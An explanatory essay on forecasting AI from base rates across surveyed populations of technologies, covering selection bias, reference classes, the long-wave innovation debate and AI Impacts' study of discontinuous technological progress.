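# Surveying whole populations of technologies instead of picking precedents for AI

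## Why memorable examples mislead and what a base rate adds

Forecasts about artificial intelligence often rest on precedents, which are past technologies or events cited as guides to what AI will do, such as the atomic bomb, electricity or the dot-com crash. A smaller group of researchers instead gathers many technologies under a stated rule and counts how many showed some outcome, such as a sudden jump in performance. They start their forecasts about AI from that share, which is called a base rate. A base rate describes a population, meaning all the cases a claim is about, including the ones nobody remembers.

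Scholars, like the press, often argue from single precedents. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history, either alone or alongside other fields. Hatz searched only for works that use the analogy, so the count doesn't show what share of AI governance research relies on it, but 43 is still a lot of works drawing on one technology.

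### One claim, two precedents

Someone who claims that AI will arrive as a sudden break rather than a gradual change can cite nuclear weapons. Grace (2015) notes in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that in 1940 nobody had ever made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best explosive was 4,500 times as potent. AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's article on its blog, measured the jump in explosive power per kilogram in *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* and found that it equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

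An opponent can cite electricity. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI's economic and social effects to take decades, because people and organisations are slow to adopt new methods.

Both sides have their facts right, but each precedent also supports the other side under a different measure. Per dollar, the first atomic bombs were no clear advance. AI Impacts estimates that the explosive power of one ton of TNT cost about $16,800 in an early plutonium bomb, or $111,000 with the cost of the Manhattan Project spread over the first nine bombs, against roughly $10,400 for TNT itself. (The evidence is thin, and the TNT figure covers only the explosive filling.) Electricity can also look fast. According to Devine (1983), steam engines supplied around 80 percent of the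 capacity for driving machinery at the turn of the twentieth century. By 1929, 45 years after electric motors were first used in a factory, they supplied about 78 percent. Devine calls this perhaps the "most rapid and complete transition in energy use".

The two sides disagree less once they say what they mean by "sudden". In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that they expect slow effects on society even if the abilities of AI systems keep growing fast. A leap in explosive power per kilogram is evidence about abilities, and the spread of motors through factories is evidence about use, so a person could accept both precedents. But even if the two sides discuss only performance, each can search the whole history of technology for a case that suits it, and with so many to choose from, each will find one. An example proves that an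 outcome can happen, but to learn how often it happens, somebody has to look at the technologies that neither side thought to mention.

### What selective memory does to a share

An invented example shows how much memory can distort estimates of a base rate. Suppose that out of 1,000 technologies, 50 (5 percent) improved in a sudden jump and the other 950 improved gradually. Sudden jumps make good stories, so suppose also that people remember each technology that jumped with probability 0.5 and each of the others with probability 0.05. On average, they will remember 25 that jumped and 47.5 that didn't, so jumps will make up 25 / 72.5, or about 34 percent, of the remembered cases. Even someone who gave every remembered case equal weight would overestimate the base rate almost sevenfold.

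In general, let *p* be the share of jumpers in the population, *a* the probability that people remember a jumper, and *b* the probability that they remember any other technology. The share of jumpers among remembered cases, *q*, is

q = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Anyone who knows *a* and *b* can run the calculation backwards:

p = qb / (qb + (1 − q)a)

With the numbers above, this gives 5 percent. Only the ratio of *a* to *b* matters, as the odds show. The true odds of a jump are 1 to 19, and selective recall multiplies them by *a*/*b* = 10, so the remembered odds are 10 to 19. If nobody knows the ratio, we can infer very little from the remembered share. A remembered share of 34 percent is consistent with a true share of 34 percent if people recall both kinds equally well, 21 percent if they recall jumpers twice as well, and 1 percent if they recall them fifty times as well.

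The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman measured a small version of this effect in *Availability* (1973). They played people recorded lists, each under two minutes long, of 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. One group wrote down the names they could recall, on average 12.3 of the famous ones and 8.4 of the others. That makes *a* about 0.65 and *b* 0.42, a ratio of only about 1.5, and raises the share of famous names from 49 percent on the tape to 59 percent in memory. A second group judged whether the list held more men or more women, and 80 of its 99 members wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. The true shares were nearly equal, which made the error easy, but the gap in fame between the atomic bomb and a forgotten improvement in paint is surely wider than the gap between Elizabeth Taylor and Lana Turner, two of the names on the lists.

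Nobody has values of *a* and *b* for the history of technology. To estimate them, a researcher would need a list of technologies compiled without regard to fame, and would then check how many of them people remember. But a researcher with that list could simply count the jumpers on it, so the formula is more useful as a reason to make the list than as a substitute for it.

Selective recall is a form of selection bias, the error that arises when the outcome under study affects which cases enter the sample. Written records have a similar problem, called survivorship bias, because failed and abandoned technologies leave fewer traces. Suppose that all 50 jumpers in the example left a record but only half of the other 950 did. Even a researcher who counted every recorded technology would find 50 jumpers among 525 cases, or 9.5 percent. That is much closer to 5 percent than the 34 percent from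 memory, but still nearly double the true rate. The size of this error depends on the source of the list, such as an encyclopedia or a patent register.

Picking memorable examples also undermines claims about causes. Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch, who study technology bubbles, describe a breeder who examines the diets of horses that won the American Triple Crown and finds that most ate more oats and grains than vegetables. The horses that finished last may have eaten the same. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch argue that anyone who wants to know what causes an outcome has to look at cases where it did not happen. So instead of generalising from the dot-com boom, which they knew well, they examined 58 major innovations that might or might not have set off speculation.

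### The inside view and the outside view

Even a forecaster with a good list may not use it. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) distinguishes singular information about the case at hand, such as a new novel's author, style and plot, from distributional information about the outcomes of similar cases, such as how well novels sell. People rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable, and neglect distributional information. The paper calls reasoning from the details of the case the "internal approach" and reasoning from the record of similar cases the "external approach". These are now usually called the inside view and the outside view.

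The main example is the planning fallacy, which is underestimating how long a project will take despite long experience with late ones. A building opens on time only if no delivery fails, no strike breaks out, no storm hits the site, and none of many other possible mishaps occurs. Each is unlikely, but with twenty independent mishaps at 5 percent each, the chance that at least one occurs is 64 percent. A planner who considers the details one at a time tends to overlook this combined risk. Adding a margin for delays rarely helps enough, because the new estimate stays too close to the first. A planner who takes the outside view sets aside the individual mishaps and looks at how long similar projects usually take.

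Kahneman once belonged to a team that was writing a textbook. After one member, an expert on such projects, gave an estimate in line with everyone else's, Kahneman asked how similar teams had fared. In the version that Jason Collins retells in *The outside view*, the expert answered that about 40 percent had never finished and that none had finished in less than seven years. The team itself took eight years. Memorable anecdotes like this one are weak evidence, and Kahneman wrote in *McKinsey Quarterly* that the accuracy of the outside-view forecast was "surely a fluke" that should not count in favour of the method. The case for the outside view has to rest on the general grounds that a well-chosen set of similar cases shows roughly where the answer lies.

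Neither view has to displace the other. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a way to combine them:

estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

ρ is the correlation between past predictions of this kind and the actual outcomes. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, books of its type sell 4,000 on average, and the editor can pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80 percent of the time. Kahneman and Tversky get a rough value for ρ by doubling the 80 percent and subtracting one, which gives 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. If the editor's impressions had no relation to sales, ρ would be zero and every book of this type should get the same forecast of 4,000. Kahneman and Tversky offered the procedure as a suggestion and had not tested it systematically. For AI, ρ is hard to estimate because few people have made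 enough forecasts about transformative technologies, and waited for the results, to know how good their impressions are.

To use a class average, a forecaster must first choose a reference class, the group of past cases to which the new case is assigned. The editor could pick all hardcover novels, books on the same topic, or books by the same author. The widest class gives the most reliable statistics but may have little to do with the book, while the narrowest may hold too few cases to show what can happen. AI could be grouped with all inventions, with general-purpose technologies such as electricity, or with software, and each class may have a different base rate. LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View*, a forum's overview of the debate, points to essays on what follows from having several outside views at once, and to one in favor of dropping the term because people now apply it to too many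 kinds of argument. That complaint is fair, because saying "I take the outside view" doesn't support a forecast about AI until the speaker names the class and explains why AI belongs in it.

### If AI is unlike everything on the list

A survey can correct for selective recall because it selects technologies by a rule rather than by fame. But it cannot show by itself that AI resembles those technologies. Some people expect AI systems to repeatedly improve their own design, faster than human engineers could. If they are right, AI has a property that no explosive or engine has had, and the base rate for those technologies may be a poor guide. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie largely outside the systems, so better technical design cannot remove them. A survey of past technologies cannot settle this disagreement.

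Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some problems are "essentially unique", and gave the example of a 1970s forecast of the demand for nuclear energy in 2000. They also warned that knowing a case closely, or being deeply involved in it, makes it seem more unusual than it is. This warning is particularly relevant to people who build AI or worry about it for a living. Kahneman and Tversky's partial remedy was to choose a quantity that can be compared across cases. For example, two very different projects are easier to compare by the percentage each went over budget than by their costs. The figure of 7,000 years of progress in explosives uses the same idea. Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress lets a researcher compare a bomb with a bridge.

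A forecaster who thinks AI differs from past technologies can estimate how much that difference should change the base rate. Suppose 5 percent of past technologies made a sudden jump, and some feature of AI was six times as common among those technologies as among the rest. The odds of a jump for AI then rise from 1:19 to 6:19, a probability of 24 percent. The forecaster can't check the factor of six by studying only the technologies that jumped, because it also depends on how common the feature was among the others. If no past technology had the feature, the survey can't provide this multiplier. The forecaster then has to argue from how AI works, and one closely studied case can be more useful for that than a survey of many.

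### What one case can teach

Nuclear weapons, for example, count in a survey as one jump among others. Grace traced that jump to physics. Older explosives release chemical energy, atomic bombs release nuclear energy, and there is nothing in between. A writer in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a forum discussion, considers the argument for a jump much stronger for nuclear weapons than for any other technology, because physics allows only a discrete list of kinds of energy. A mechanism like this also helps predict which other technologies might jump, which a base rate alone cannot do. AI Impacts suggests that energy storage might one day make a similar leap in density, since nuclear fuel holds so much more energy than chemical fuel.

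Close study also weakened the bomb as a precedent for AI. People who compare the two are often thinking of critical mass. A growing pile of fissile material does little until it reaches a certain size, when a chain reaction takes off, and an AI system might similarly reach a level at which it begins to improve itself rapidly. Grace shows that critical mass explains almost none of the historical jump in explosive power. Chemical explosives work by chain reactions too. And physicists discovered fission only in 1938, less than seven years before the first test, so even if bombs had grown gradually stronger over that whole period, each year would have brought about a thousand years of progress at the old rate. The jump came from the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, and Grace sees "no obvious analog in AI" to that gap. The critical-mass analogy may still hold, but the 7,000-year jump does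 little to support it.

Hatz defends single precedents on other grounds. Nuclear history gives strategists a vocabulary, and some have adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states deter each other by threatening to attack AI infrastructure. It also widens the range of policies that people will discuss, since statesmen of the 1940s seriously considered putting atomic energy under international control. Neither use requires the bomb to be a typical technology, so a low base rate doesn't undermine them.

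The third use that Hatz describes, the cautionary lesson, is more open to error. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control, and one study in the review attributes this to the plan seeming to cement American dominance. Another study lists Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Hatz also reports the methodological worries that this is only one case, that we can't see what would have happened otherwise, and that the historical record may be biased. With one failed plan and five candidate causes, even perfect archives might not show which cause mattered most. The first study begins to address this by comparing the plan with the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the superpowers accepted once each was vulnerable to the other.

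## How a population of technologies is defined

Researchers who survey a population of technologies instead of picking a precedent must first choose a unit of analysis, a sampling frame and an inclusion rule. The unit of analysis is what counts as one case, which could be an invention, a product, a performance metric, an industry or a project. The sampling frame is the list from which the researchers draw cases, such as an encyclopedia page or a patent register. The inclusion rule is the stated test for whether a case enters the sample. Researchers who agree on the historical facts can still report different base rates because they made these choices differently.

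### One cotton gin or twenty-four

A cotton gin is a machine that pulls the seeds out of cotton so that spinners can use the fibres. A survey could count Eli Whitney's gin of 1793 as one case or as eight, because AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists eight metrics that a new gin might improve. They include the cotton a machine can gin per minute in a laboratory, the cotton each worker gins per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, and the number of injuries to workers. Even these metrics are not fully specific, because a researcher also has to decide which sources to accept and how long to search for them. Indian workers had used hand-turned roller gins for centuries before Whitney, and Hodgen Holmes patented a gin with saw blades in 1796, so counting all three machines separately on each of the eight metrics gives 24 cases.

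Suppose a survey covers 20 technologies and only the cotton gin jumped, so the base rate is 5 percent. If the researcher splits the gin into eight metrics, five of which jumped, and leaves the other 19 technologies whole, the same history gives 5 jumps among 27 cases, or 19 percent. The five jumps also share one cause, so they are much weaker evidence than jumps in five unrelated technologies would be.

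Splitting every technology into metrics would be consistent, but it would change the question from whether a technology jumps on any metric to whether it jumps on a particular one. If each technology had eight metrics, each with an independent 5 percent chance of jumping, then 34 percent of technologies (1 − 0.95⁸) would jump on at least one. Someone who predicts that AI will jump on at least one measure should therefore start from 34 percent, rather than the 5 percent that applies to a single measure named in advance.

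### Do basic innovations cluster in depressions?

The longest-running dispute over such decisions concerns long waves, supposed swings in economic growth lasting about fifty years. The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in *Business Cycles* (1939) that radical innovations such as railways drive these waves. Simon Kuznets replied in a review that the theory needed radical innovations to cluster in time, and that Schumpeter had not shown that they do. Testing this required a list of radical innovations with a date for each.

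John Jewkes, David Sawers and Richard Stillerman had already made a list for another purpose, to find out whether individual inventors still mattered in the age of the corporate laboratory. In *The Sources of Invention* (1958), a summary of their study reprinted by the Foundation for Economic Education, Jewkes explains that they picked about sixty twentieth-century inventions, from acrylic fibres to the zip fastener, as a "fair cross-section" of technical progress. Individuals had done much of the pioneering work in more than half. The choice of unit and period favoured this result, because the study left out the later development of inventions, when companies often became involved, and ended before atomic energy and space satellites. Jewkes acknowledged both limits, but doubted that the newest discoveries made the earlier record irrelevant.

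Gerhard Mensch drew on these cases in *Stalemate in Technology* (1975) to answer Kuznets. Mensch distinguished basic innovations, which create new industries, from improvements to existing products, and concluded that basic innovations cluster in the depths of depressions such as those of the 1880s and 1930s. Mensch argued that firms rely on their existing technologies in good times and risk adopting radically new ones only when profits collapse.

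In 1981, John Clark, Christopher Freeman and Luc Soete objected to the source of Mensch's list, the way he had selected cases from that source, and the dates. In *Long Waves*, a review of the whole debate, Silverberg (2003) explains that Jewkes's cases were not meant to be a representative sample and concerned invention more than innovation. The criticism about representativeness is a little harsh, because Jewkes did aim for a cross-section. But cases that are good enough for comparing lone inventors with laboratories may still cover some decades better than others, and Mensch needed balanced coverage.

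The dates mattered because years can pass between an invention and its first commercial success. Large-scale production of the zip fastener, for example, began many years after its invention. The same technology can fall in a boom or a slump depending on which event the compiler dates. Clark, Freeman and Soete found weaker bunching than Mensch had, mostly at the start of an upswing rather than in the depression before it. They also thought an innovation affects the economy when it spreads, so the year of its introduction matters less than Mensch assumed.

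Other researchers then compiled their own lists. *Are there Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations?* (Kleinknecht, 1987) compared Mensch's 133 basic innovations with 158 collected by Jacob van Duijn and 170 from *Long Waves in World Industrial Production, Energy Consumption, Innovations, Inventions, and Patents* (Haustein and Neuwirth, 1982). Van Duijn's list overlapped only modestly with Haustein and Neuwirth's. Compilers also gave different dates for nominally the same innovation. For instance, one dated the steamship from its first commercial success and another from its first Atlantic crossing.

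Kleinknecht added the three lists together, so an innovation on all of them counted three times. He reasoned that the more compilers agreed on an innovation, the more surely it was "basic". The combined list didn't support Mensch's narrow clusters, and Kleinknecht conceded that Clark, Freeman and Soete had been right about this. But the list did show broad waves after the mid-nineteenth century.

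Whether anyone saw those waves depended on where they drew the boundaries between periods. Solomos Solomou divided van Duijn's list at the dates of Mensch's clusters and found an almost perfectly random pattern. Kleinknecht took periods of fast and slow growth from an earlier study of economic output, moved them all twelve years earlier on the theory that innovation leads growth, and found significant differences in the same list. For Haustein and Neuwirth's list, Kleinknecht's periods give these figures (the variances are the squares of the standard deviations that Kleinknecht reports):

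| Period | Expected innovation | Average per year | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1861–1881 | low | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 1881–1901 | high | 1.76 | 2.89 |
| 1901–1927 | low | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 1927–1962 | high | 1.44 | 1.80 |
| 1962–1972 | low | 1.27 | 1.22 |

The average rises and falls as Kleinknecht expected, and every change except the last is statistically significant. Leads of ten and fifteen years gave similar results. But the lead seems to have come from comparing these same lists with economic growth, and Silverberg objects that periods fitted this way may be above or below average only by chance.

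### How much bunching chance produces

Luck produces more bunching than most people expect. If innovations arrive independently at an average rate of μ per year, the number *Y* in any one year follows a Poisson distribution:

Pr(Y = j) = e^(−μ) μ^j / j!

If innovations occur independently at random and average one a year, 37 percent of years will have none and 8 percent will have three or more. A century would contain about eight of these busier years, which a historian might mistake for bursts of creativity. Silverberg faults both Kleinknecht and Solomou for using tests designed for data that follow a bell curve instead of testing whether the counts depart from this random pattern.

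One way to check is to compare the variance with the mean, because the two are equal in a Poisson distribution. A variance above the mean is called overdispersion, and it indicates some kind of clustering. In the table, the variance is close to the mean in the three lean periods and well above it in the two rich ones, although each period has too few years for this to be strong evidence.

Silverberg and Bart Verspagen tested a longer series. They merged van Duijn's list with Haustein and Neuwirth's, counted each innovation once, and used the earlier date wherever the two differed, according to de Groot and Franses's *Cycles in basic innovations* (2005). The series runs from 1764 to 1976 and never has more than eight innovations in a year. Silverberg and Verspagen compared a Poisson model, in which the average rate follows a smooth trend, with a negative binomial model, in which the rate also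 varies at random around the trend. The negative binomial model fitted significantly better, so innovations clustered more than a smooth trend alone would produce. But they found no regular interval between clusters, and no sign that a burst of innovation makes another burst more likely soon afterwards. Their *Breaking the waves* (2003) concludes that those who believed in long waves driven by clusters had "stretched the statistical evidence too far".

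The compilers may have produced even this modest clustering. Kleinknecht warns that a researcher may investigate some historical periods more carefully than others. Uneven attention would make a list show more innovations in some years than in others even if innovations had arrived at a steady rate, and fitting a negative binomial model can't distinguish this effect from real clustering.

De Groot and Franses then used the same merged list to argue that innovations come in cycles. They fitted cycles of every length from 1 to 66 years, one at a time, and kept the five lengths around which the fit was best (5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years). When they put all five into one model, the 13-year and 34-year cycles were not statistically significant. The p-values for the other three are low, but they don't account for the search through 66 candidates, which makes a chance fit likely. The data also cover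 only three and a half repeats of the longest cycle. De Groot and Franses assumed steady exponential growth in the number of innovations, whereas Silverberg and Verspagen had found that a curved trend fits better, so the curve may account for some of the long cycle.

The cycles don't match the long wave consistently either. Before about 1850, innovation was low when the economy was low, but from the 1880s it was high at those times. The finding that has held up best is that dates of basic innovations are somewhat more bunched than they would be if the innovations arrived independently, but this is the weakest finding in the dispute and far from enough to support Mensch's theory.

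### What each kind of list leaves out

All these lists rest on expert judgment about which innovations are basic. They also date an innovation from its first successful commercial use, so they exclude technologies that never succeeded and cannot be used to estimate how often promising technologies fail. Later work that takes its cases from these lists, such as Goldfarb and Kirsch's study of bubbles, has the same limit.

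Asking more experts makes a list less dependent on one compiler's taste. The Science Policy Research Unit (SPRU) at the University of Sussex asked several hundred specialists to name significant innovations that British industry had introduced since 1945, and collected thousands. Specialists can name innovations that general historians haven't heard of, such as particular textile machines. But specialists in different industries may judge significance differently, so comparing totals across industries is risky.

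SWINNO, a database of Swedish innovations, relies on trade journals. Researchers go through the journals issue by issue and record the new products and processes that the editors reported. The editors chose them when they were new, before anyone knew which would last, so the database includes innovations that the market later rejected and people forgot. This is a big advantage over lists made in hindsight. But the method favours firms with something to sell, because a company that improves a process inside its own factory has little reason to tell a journalist.

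Encyclopedias and biographical dictionaries can be selective even when their editors had no theory of innovation to prove. MacLeod and Nuvolari (2006), in *The Pitfalls of Prosopography*, examined the 383 inventors born between 1650 and 1850 who appear in the Victorian *Dictionary of National Biography*. Its editors started with people who already had biographies or obituaries, searched more widely for others, and printed the proposed names in a literary weekly for readers to suggest additions. The contributor who wrote the most entries on inventors had also written a book about the inventors of Birmingham, but most of the people in that book never got into the dictionary. A volume of "missing persons" published in 1993 added another 67 inventors from the same period. By comparison, historians who searched printed and archival sources found nearly 2,500 inventions from 1688 to 1851 in the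 British textile industry alone.

Who appears in a source also depends on the fashions of its time. MacLeod and Nuvolari think that editors working a century earlier would have included hardly any inventors, because the Victorians' high regard for them was new. The modern edition keeps all the old entries, so Victorian taste still shapes samples drawn from it. Searches can also miss people. When MacLeod and Nuvolari searched the online edition in 2005 for people active in technology between 1650 and 1850, the results did not include James Watt. Wikipedia, the frame for one survey of sudden jumps, may have similar problems, since its volunteer editors have their own interests.

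Patent registers record inventions near the time they were made, including many that came to nothing, and researchers can sort them into technical domains to study rates of improvement. The registers leave out whatever inventors kept secret or could not patent. Most patents are also trivial, so someone has to pick out the important ones. The patent librarian R. Baker chose about 1,000 "breakthrough" patents on 363 items, from the addressograph to the zip fastener. Most came from the British Patent Office, on the argument that Britain was so important commercially that inventors would have patented nearly everything significant there. When Kleinknecht tested the product patents, the waves were weaker than in the lists of innovations but still significant.

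Official surveys come closest to covering a whole population. European statistical offices sample firms from business registers and ask whether they have recently introduced a new product or process. Firms that introduced nothing also answer, so the results give the share of firms that innovated, which can't be calculated from a list of innovations alone. But the population is made up of firms rather than technologies, and the surveys don't track whether a particular innovation succeeded or failed. They also leave out firms that have already closed.

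Secret technologies are missing from almost every sampling frame until somebody reveals them. A researcher who read every trade journal and published patent up to July 1945 would have found no atomic bomb. Technologies from outside the West are missing for reasons such as which languages the compilers read and which patent offices the inventors used. The Indian roller gin predates patent registers, so a count based on patents starts the history of the cotton gin with Americans.

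The choice of frame can also make an omission look like a finding. Jewkes reports that Russian workers contributed to none of the sixty inventions after the Revolution, and treats this as a fact about Soviet science. That may be right, but the study's period excluded the satellite, the most obvious counterexample, and Western researchers in the 1950s could see little of what went on in Soviet laboratories.

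Older technologies also leave thinner records. In de Groot and Franses's model, the number of basic innovations grows by about 1 percent a year, or ninefold between 1764 and 1976. Nobody can tell from the list how much of this growth is faster innovation and how much is better record-keeping. Lists can also miss recent innovations. Kleinknecht cautions that major innovations often take years to recognise, so an apparent decline in the 1960s may only mean that compilers had not yet noticed the important ones.

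### How to check a sample

No frame is complete, so it matters whether a researcher's choices could have produced the result. The best protection against this is to fix the unit, the frame and the inclusion rule before knowing the outcomes. If Kleinknecht had published the twelve-year lead before seeing any innovation dates, Silverberg's complaint about convenient periods would have been much weaker. Historians usually know how a famous technology turned out, but they can write down a rule and apply it to names they don't recognise.

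Rules still need judgment, so at least two people should apply them without seeing each other's answers. Simple agreement between them can be misleading when the outcome is rare. Suppose two coders each label 5 percent of technologies as sudden jumps, completely at random. They will agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5 percent, of the cases. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

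Coders who agreed on 95 percent of these technologies would score (0.95 − 0.905) / 0.095 = 0.47, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Researchers should also publish which cases they left out and why, as AI Impacts does in part by listing suggested technologies that it left out of its study. An exclusion may change the result. Kleinknecht tested only the product patents in Baker's collection, and wrote in an endnote that the process patents "show a different pattern". A reader who missed the endnote would think the whole collection supported the waves.

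Finally, the result should hold when a different list is used. Kleinknecht checked this by running the tests on each list separately as well as on the combined list. The drop in innovation after 1962 was significant in the combined list but not in Haustein and Neuwirth's. But a second list is a strong check only if its compiler worked independently, and van Duijn, Haustein and Neuwirth all knew Mensch's list when they made theirs. Kleinknecht found a similar pattern after removing Mensch's cases, but this could not remove Mensch's influence on what the others had thought to include.

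When two lists really are independent, their overlap gives a rough idea of how many cases both have missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. If the lists have *n₁* and *n₂* entries and share *m* of them, the estimated population is

N = n₁n₂ / m

If two lists of 158 and 170 innovations had 85 in common (an invented figure), the implied population would be 316, including 73 that appeared on neither list. The true number would probably be higher, because famous innovations tend to appear on both lists and inflate the overlap. The method also estimates only the number of technologies that the compilers could have found, which excludes any that left no record.

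## The AI Impacts search for sudden jumps in technological progress

AI Impacts wanted to know how often technologies improve in sudden jumps, as a starting point for judging whether AI will. In August 2015 the group knew of only two good examples, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors, so AI Impacts (2015) offered $50 to $500 for each new example, with about $500 for one as good as nuclear weapons. Ideally, the jump would amount to more than twenty times a normal year's progress, happen in less than a year, and affect a broad category of technology rather than one version of some software.

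The offer closed in November 2016. The researchers also asked on Facebook and Quora, asked people they knew, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. According to AI Impacts, this produced around ninety suggestions, of which about fifty remain unexamined or unfinished. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a page the group updated until 2020, reports 21 finished case studies covering 38 trends. A trend is one metric followed over time, and a case study can cover several; the one on tall structures covers four. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020), which summarizes the results, gives the number of trends as 37 in one place and 38 in another, but the published percentages fit 38.

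The researchers chose metrics that seemed likely to contain a jump and had data that were easy to find. They avoided metrics that would jump for boring reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, and near copies of metrics they already knew had jumped.

### Turning a jump into years

AI Impacts calls a jump a discontinuity and measures it in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a metric stood at *y₀* in year *t₀* and reaches *y₁* in year *t₁*. If it had been growing in a straight line by *r* units a year, the size of the discontinuity is

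D = (y₁ − y₀) / r − (t₁ − t₀)

In the project's own example, a metric that has been growing by two units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. The 200 extra units represent 100 years of progress. Five years really did pass, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If the metric had been growing exponentially, at a continuous rate *g*, the first term changes:

D = ln(y₁ / y₀) / g − (t₁ − t₀)

At a growth rate of a third of a percent a year, which is also two units a year at a level of 600, the same jump equals about 81 years of progress.

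Subtracting the elapsed time means that catching up to the past trend doesn't count as a discontinuity. If a metric stalls for a century and then makes all the missing progress at once, the discontinuity is zero.

Researchers use the most judgment in estimating the previous rate of progress. For each new data point, they decide whether the trend so far looks linear or exponential and how far back it goes, then take the average growth between its first and last points. They rarely look for other kinds of curve. When progress speeds up, they don't start a new trend until two data points in a row show unusually fast progress.

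AI Impacts records every discontinuity of more than ten years. It calls those below 100 years moderate and the rest large, so the 95-year example is just short of large. It calls a discontinuity robust if a researcher judges that the new point clearly departs from a well-established trend. Columbus's second voyage shows why the project needed this test. It was much faster than the first, which makes it a discontinuity of 1,465 years in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. But AI Impacts attributes the difference to factors such as experience, luck, and the fact that on the second voyage Columbus intended to go where he landed.

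Measuring jumps in years of progress makes it much harder for a fast-moving technology to show a large one. A century of progress is a 2.7-fold improvement in a metric that grows by 1 percent a year, but about a quadrillion-fold improvement in one that doubles every two years. A tenfold jump would be a large discontinuity in the first metric but wouldn't reach the ten-year threshold in the second.

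### Ten large robust jumps

AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014) lists ten events that caused a large robust discontinuity in at least one metric. The sizes below come from the main project page and the individual case studies.

| Event | Metric | Discontinuity in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
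| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of passengers and of weapons | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
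| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Five more events caused moderate robust discontinuities: the warship HMS *Warrior*, the Eiffel Tower, the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, a set of pellets shot into space in 1957, and the Burj Khalifa. Another 48 events put a metric at least ten years, and often more than a hundred, ahead of its earlier trend, but that trend was too short, noisy or sparse for the jump to be remarkable. Grace expects the data to contain many small errors, but would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the robust events.

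Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large robust discontinuity. The share is 43 percent when counted by case study, since the twelve trends belong to nine of the 21 case studies. Some case studies account for several of these trends, as with the Pyramid of Djoser, which broke the record in three overlapping measures of height.

On average, a trend had about one large robust discontinuity per thousand years. AI Impacts calculated a rate for each trend and then averaged the rates, which gives a short trend as much weight as a long one. Suppose one trend covers 100 years and another covers 10,000, and each has one jump. The average of their rates is about 0.005 a year, but the pooled rate, two jumps in 10,100 years, is only about 0.0002. When AI Impacts pooled the years of all its trends, it also got about 0.0002 a year, but that figure depends heavily on how many millennia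 of poor early data a researcher includes. So the rate of one per thousand years describes this mixture of trends and can't be assumed to hold for others.

Large robust discontinuities also accounted for 14 percent of the progress in an average trend. The chance that the next big improvement will arrive in a jump is therefore higher than the chance that a jump will happen next year, which is low. The results moved Grace toward thinking that jumps are more common than they had seemed, though still not very common. Grace had earlier taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that few existed, but people later suggested better ones, and the researchers found many discontinuities where they weren't particularly looking for them.

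### Where the jumps gather

AI Impacts sorted the metrics by what they measure. A feature is a quality that people value but is not the main point of the activity, such as the size of a ship, while a performance metric is closer to the main point. Product metrics concern goods that people use, and technical metrics concern basic physical quantities.

| Kind of metric | Trends | Discontinuities over 10 years | Trends with at least one |
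|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 73 | 13 |
| Technical features | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| All others | 8 | 5 | 1 |

Product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other metrics. These averages include discontinuities that weren't robust, and at least 37 of the 88 discontinuities come from six trends, two for the size of British warships and four for the height of structures. The share of trends with at least one discontinuity is less affected by a few trends like these, and it was also higher for product features (13 of 16) than for the other metrics (7 of 22).

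One possible reason is that a builder can usually improve a single feature by giving up something else. The Paris Gun, which the German army wanted for frightening Parisians, fired shells about 25 miles into the air, but its payload was small, its barrel wore out quickly, and it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building, in which case the jump is better evidence about demand than about technology. The project looked at only three metrics meant to capture overall value, including costs, and found no jumps in them. But these were the hardest metrics to measure, so the researchers could easily have missed some jumps.

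Four of the ten large robust events come from three metrics of speed across the Atlantic. The result for telegraphs depends on the length of the message. AI Impacts measured how fast a 140-character message could cross. The 1858 cable, which worked for about a month, took 16 hours to send 98 words, while a ship needed a week or more. But the ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts found no discontinuity in the total capacity of cables under the Atlantic from 1956 to 2018.

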